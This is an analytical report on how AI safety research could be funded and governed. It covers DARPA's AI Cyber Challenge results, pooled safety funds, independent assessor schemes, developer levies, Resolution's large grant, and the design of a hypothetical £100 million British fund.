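DARPA used prizes instead of grants to develop AI tools for repairing software. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 with support from AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source software, and teams built AI systems to find and repair the flaws without human help. DARPA (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes, which teams could accept only if they agreed to release their systems.

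| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77% or 86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61% or 68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The organisers published two sets of percentages for the AIxCC final because they used different totals. DARPA's higher figures match the 63 challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, a government health research agency that worked with DARPA on the competition. The lower figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which counted 70 known flaws. On either count, the teams repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. They also wrote 11 repairs for real flaws that had not been planted.

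DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. The cost per flaw is higher because several teams could complete the same task. Neither figure includes the prizes or the time engineers spent building the systems.

With a prize, the funder can check the result before paying, so taxpayers risk less on a team that fails. However, checking the result doesn't show whether the progress would have happened without the prize. AI models improved quickly between the competition's two rounds, and the final used software from 28 projects instead of five, so it is impossible to tell how much of the progress came from the prize. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, identified technical advances by the teams and limitations they had not overcome.

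DARPA also planned for adoption from the start. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and that all seven finalists were to release their tools for anyone to use. DARPA and ARPA-H provided another $1.4 million to help get the tools adopted, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). Making a tool free removes one obstacle, but open-source maintainers still need time to install it and check its repairs. How many of them keep using it is a better test of effectiveness, but the competition could not measure that.

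### What the evidence compares

None of these evaluations compares centralised, networked and mixed coordination. Howell and colleagues come closest by comparing two ways of choosing topics, but the Air Force ran both centrally.

| Evidence | Comparison | Tests a form of coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech | Members with other chipmakers | No, only membership of one consortium |
| Defence research | Industries and companies with more or less public money | No, only the effect of funding |
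| Air Force grants | Narrow winners with narrow losers, in open and conventional competitions | Partly, since it tests who chooses the topic |
| Digital Security by Design | Results with the programme's own targets | No, only one programme |
| AI Cyber Challenge | The final with the semifinal | No, only one prize |

The ECHO study of cybersecurity networks did not measure how well they performed. Even with such measurements, it would be difficult to compare networks fairly with central bodies. If a central body spent £60 million to produce 12 tools that companies adopted, and a network spent £20 million to produce six, the network would have got more from each pound, but it might have had an easier subject or built on earlier work. An evaluator would need several programmes of each kind, with similar aims and budgets, to separate the effect of coordination from other factors.

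### Results from AI safety funding

The main figures AI safety funders have announced are funding amounts and numbers of grants, such as the Alignment Project's 60 awards. These figures cannot show whether the research was good or whether it led a developer to change a deployed system.

Counting papers would help only a little in judging effectiveness. Digital Security by Design had 209 publications before anyone could buy a product that used its technology. Papers are a better measure for theoretical work, where the first aim is a correct proof, but a developer still has to turn the proof into something that works on a real model.

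It is too early to expect much from the Alignment Project, because many of its projects must still be under way. But the researchers who received the AI Safety Fund's first grants in April 2024 have had time to finish, so it is reasonable to expect the Frontier Model Forum to report what their work produced.

The 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund could also serve as a comparison group. If, for example, 12 of them (29%) carried out their projects with other funding, and the winners would have done so at the same rate, then about £8 million of the £27 million paid for research that would have happened anyway. The true sum might be higher, since the winners presumably had stronger proposals and could have found other funding more easily.

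With 101 shortlisted teams, such a comparison could detect only large effects. If half of the unfunded teams produced a useful result, about 70% of the funded teams would have to do the same for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Pooling several rounds or funds would give a more precise answer, but only if the funders kept similar records on the teams they turned down.

Adoption will be harder to trace in AI than it was at the Air Force, whose contracts leave a public record. An AI company can use a published method without telling anyone, or reject it without explaining why. The companies that support the two pooled funds know which results they have used in their systems. They could publish that information, but an outside evaluator would still have to check it because the companies would be judging research they helped pay for.

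## Arrangements proposed for AI safety research

AI companies know which safety methods they use, and they have the most advanced models, most of the computing power needed to study those models, and many of the people who understand them. Most proposals for funding AI safety research cover money more fully than access to models.

### Models, experts and time

In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. By 2023 the computing for its Gemini model cost almost $200 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute. An ordinary university could have afforded the first but not the second. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five companies at the frontier. A fund may therefore need the same company as a donor, a supplier of models and the subject of its research.

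Outside researchers can pay to use an AI model that is on sale, just as they can buy a car without its maker's cooperation, but they cannot buy access to a model that its developer has yet to release. Resolution, the alignment non-profit that Geoffrey Irving co-founded, warned that developers may refuse to share unreleased models with outsiders who lack strong security. Where a government also has a say, developers may be unable to share them at all. Large organisations can fund security more easily because they can spread its cost over many projects. A hypothetical £5 million secure laboratory would use up the money for 11 average Alignment Project awards, but a hundred projects could share it for £50,000 each.

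Experts are scarce too. Resolution pays well above university and non-profit rates but can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It also described the shortage of experienced researchers as one limit on how fast funders can spend. Some new money will therefore move researchers from one non-profit to another without increasing the total. A fund with strict conflict-of-interest rules also loses many of its best potential reviewers, because they work for its sponsors.

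Research results can be out of date before anyone uses them. British officials estimated in April 2026 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, a team that took six months to win a grant and 18 months to finish its research would report when models were 64 times as capable, by that measure, as when it applied. The trend may not last, and a theorem goes out of date more slowly than a test of a particular chatbot. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) did not have this problem when it checked the Six Cities study, because human lungs did not change in the meantime.

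### A fund for outside assessors

Small organisations that test AI models often depend on payments from the companies whose models they test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

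A charge based on capital spending would tend to favour companies that rent their computing power. A company that builds its own data centres would pay the charge on their full cost, while a rival that rents the same chips would usually record the rent as an operating expense and might pay almost nothing. A charge on all computing costs would treat the two more equally.

Payment would also be voluntary, at least at first, so a company could leave after a harsh assessment. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start the scheme by expanding its AI Safety Fund. As a precedent, they cited the fund's original outside administrator, which had announced two months earlier that it would close.

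Others doubt that private assessors should come first. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that a government could be faster and more independent, with only about five companies to examine. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would begin with government examiners because no healthy market of outside assessors exists. Private assessors would join once they had enough capacity. In the last phase, a developer would choose one assessor for each area of risk and the government would assign another, so a lenient assessor would be easier to spot.

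ARI's plan needs a much larger government body than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests a cheaper arrangement in which companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the tests. This would give company funding less direct influence over the results, though whoever builds a test can still influence what it measures.

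Company money is not always easy to distinguish from other money. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit AVERI in January 2026 to campaign for outside audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies, The Decoder reported. Those donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, but many AI company employees also own shares that could lose value after a bad audit.

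### A multilateral institute, or a small one with an endowment

In May 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues' *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* set out a detailed plan for an international institute. The United States would host it at a university, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) as its main sponsor. Other governments would contribute in proportion to their resources, in cash or in kind. The governments would set the strategy and broad priorities together, but an independent academic committee would choose the projects. The plan covered AI research in general, so a safety institute would need a narrower mission.

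Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to set it up:

- A federally funded research centre can get large, stable budgets, but it takes longest to establish and works mainly for the US government.
- An endowment can run with little administration, but its income may not keep up with costs. The US–Israel Binational Science Foundation has had no increase in its endowment since 1984.
- An NSF cooperative agreement is quick and flexible, but the sums are usually small. NSF's own AI institutes receive up to $4 million a year each.

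They preferred the cooperative agreement, at least at first, and advised starting with a few close allies because talks among many countries could be slow. Europe's cybersecurity centre, for example, took more than three years to gain control of its own budget. A harder problem has emerged since the plan was proposed, which is that members could pay for an institute in America and still not get the access they wanted. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain, one of the allies the plan lists.

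Governments, companies and foundations can pool large sums when they want to build something. Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Its backers can use its data sets and open tools, whereas safety research may produce reasons not to release a product.

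Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposed a much smaller institute, where about 14 scholars with $12 million a year would study how AI companies and governments behave. They would not need access to proprietary models. Donors would give an endowment they could never take back, and the institute would be far from any capital city. Wallsten pointed out that the US government had repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years, and that Oxford had closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

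If the institute spent 4% of its endowment a year, it would need an endowment of $300 million. That is feasible, but at the same rate a technical programme costing £100 million a year would need £2.5 billion. An endowment would also prevent donors from correcting poor work, just as it would prevent them from punishing the institute for good work.

### A compulsory charge on developers

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set size will share the cost of the office that oversees them, but the charge will not fund research. They must pay it to operate such a model in the state. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither earlier versions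 of the bill nor California's similar law included the charge, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted.

Other proposed charges would fund help for people who lose their jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US House bill that would tax companies on their revenue or on tokens, the pieces of text that models process. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a tax that it would have to pay. No legislature seems to have considered a charge reserved for AI safety research. New York has a model in energy, where a State Senate budget bill let the state's energy research authority charge gas and electricity companies for part of its work.

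ARI has proposed nearly the opposite, a 25% tax credit for developers' own research on security and responsible AI. A company would pay 75 cents of each dollar, so by the earlier formula it would do extra research only if it kept at least 75% of the value. The credit would also subsidize research the company had already planned. It could still get work done quickly inside companies, where the models are, but the companies would choose the research questions.

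Revenue from a levy would not give researchers access to models that developers keep closed. A law imposing a levy would therefore also need to grant a right of access. That right would be more controversial than the levy, particularly if one country demanded access to another country's models.

### A Health Effects Institute for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for an AI institute on HEI's model, in which government and developers would share the cost but would not choose or review the studies. The closest new body may be the Youth AI Safety Institute, which the non-profit Common Sense Media is launching to test the risks of AI products for children. It has industry backing and a board of AI, education and health leaders, according to KVIA, but it is not a partnership with a regulator.

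An AI safety body could copy the committees of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) more easily than the conditions that made companies accept them. When vehicle makers agreed to HEI, the law already required them to study their exhaust. AI developers publish safety assessments under some state laws, but they have no equally broad duty to investigate harm. Without one, they would have little reason to give up control of research that might produce unwelcome findings. HEI's methods are also slow, so an AI version would need to publish quick warnings before its full reviews.

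### Tools for slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI endorsed the idea and hoped to contribute to government-led work.

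AI companies have a reason to want tools for checking whether rivals have slowed down, because without them each has a reason to carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 2 if neither did. If only one slowed down, it would gain 1 and its rival 4. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. If they could reliably check on each other, they could agree that each would slow down only while the other did, and both could gain 3. One possible tool would use records from chips to estimate how much computing a company was using to train models.

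Joint funding makes sense because such a tool would be worth little to a company that used it alone. Government money would also keep developers from controlling the tool that checks them. But in their request, the signatories did not set a budget, name anyone to run the work or explain who could order a slowdown. Funding the tools is much easier than agreeing to use them, and an agreement among companies to slow down could break competition law.

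### Resolution's grant and the Alignment Project

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a grant to Resolution that guarantees $108 million. Another $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing. The grant was for more than any of the pooled funds for AI safety research had raised.

| | Grant to Resolution | Alignment Project |
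|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation | More than six months from opening to first awards |
| Size | Up to $160 million | £27 million, or about $36 million |
| Recipients | One organisation, which can pass on a small part | 60 projects |
| Independence | One philanthropic funder | 16 backers, including AI companies |
| Accountability | To Coefficient Giving | To Parliament for the public share, but to nobody for the whole |

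The guaranteed money alone is three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it employed 60 people at an illustrative $500,000 each, including overheads, $108 million would last 3.6 years, or less if it also paid for computing. This is long enough to recruit people who would not leave a secure job for an 18-month grant.

The comparison of speed is slightly unfair to the AI Security Institute, which assessed more than 800 applications and found people whom a single funder might never have met. Coefficient Giving assessed one team with well-known leaders, though six weeks is still impressive for such a large grant.

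Resolution has no company sponsors, and its founders want to remain outside AI companies partly so they can speak loudly if they find that alignment is very hard. But it depends entirely on one funder, Coefficient Giving. The conditions on the $52 million concern staff and computing, which is better than tying the money to results, but Coefficient Giving can still decide whether to fund Resolution again. Resolution plans to look for other funders later and expects much of the new philanthropic money for AI safety to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who profit when Anthropic sells shares. Some of its future donors could therefore lose money if its research damaged an AI company.

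A large grant to one organisation brings talent together but makes a mistake more expensive. If Coefficient Giving misjudged Resolution, it could waste $108 million, whereas a failed Alignment Project study would cost about £450,000. Resolution reduces this risk by giving several research directors considerable freedom. A public body could hardly give so much money to one new organisation in six weeks, and taxpayers could reasonably object if it did.

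### An imaginary fund of £100 million a year

The rules below are for a hypothetical British fund. "Evidence" means an actual programme supports the choice, though often one in another field. "Judgment" means the choice is only a reasonable guess.

| Matter | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | £45 million from government, £45 million from a charge on large developers and £10 million from foundations, all in cash | Evidence for compulsion and cash, since members of Europe's supercomputing partnership delivered 4% of what they had pledged in kind; judgment for the split |
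| Board | Nine people without financial ties to AI developers, whom government and companies must both accept | Evidence from HEI; judgment for the number |
| Selection | Expert panels choose every project, and sponsors have no vote | Evidence from HEI, and from the tobacco industry's research centre, where executives approved some projects themselves |
| Topics | Researchers propose the topics for half the money | Evidence from the US Air Force's open competitions; judgment for the half |
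| Access to models | Large developers must admit approved researchers to a secure site | Judgment |
| Publication | Researchers report every analysis and need no sponsor's permission to publish | Evidence from HEI |
| Dangerous findings | An independent panel may delay details for 90 days at a time | Judgment, borrowing a deadline from software security |
| Exit | Funders commit for five years, and the fund names a replacement administrator in advance | Evidence from the closures of the AI Safety Fund's administrator and the Dutch platform dcypher; judgment for the five years |

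The developers' £45 million (about $60 million) would be a charge of 0.1% if the companies together spent $60 billion a year on research and development. That total is plausible, because OpenAI alone spent $19 billion in 2025. Developers below New York's $500 million revenue threshold could be exempt. The fund would accept model credits but would not count them towards the charge.

HEI spends 32 cents on management and review for each dollar of research. At that rate, £100 million would pay for about £76 million of research, enough for roughly 170 projects the size of the Alignment Project's average award. A larger fund might spend proportionally less on management and review, but providing secure access to models would add to its costs.

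The board would first have to define safety research. Wallsten counted at least four meanings of "AI safety", from making systems pursue the intended goals to designing institutions that govern them. The panels would then fund the proposals that were clearly best and draw lots among those near the cut-off, because reviewers seldom agree on those. The lottery would also let evaluators fairly compare funded and unfunded teams. Proposals to test current models would get a decision within six weeks, and theoretical projects could last three years. The lottery and both time limits are matters of judgment.

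Researchers' access to models is the least proven part of the design. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that independent boards decide who may enter secure "clean rooms", so that companies cannot admit only researchers they like. The AI Security Institute could run such a site. A developer could object to a researcher on security grounds, but the independent board would decide within two weeks. The site would keep each tested model for three years so that other teams could repeat the work after the company had replaced the model.

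An American developer might withdraw from Britain rather than comply, or the US government might forbid it to comply. The fund should therefore reserve some money, perhaps a quarter, for theoretical research and research on models that anyone can download. Otherwise, one dispute could stop the whole programme.

The fund would also need a reserve to finish its projects if the money stopped. If it awarded £76 million a year evenly in 18-month grants, projects worth £114 million would be under way at any time. On average they would be half finished, leaving £57 million still to pay. Saving £19 million a year would build that reserve in three years, but the fund would support a quarter less research during that time.
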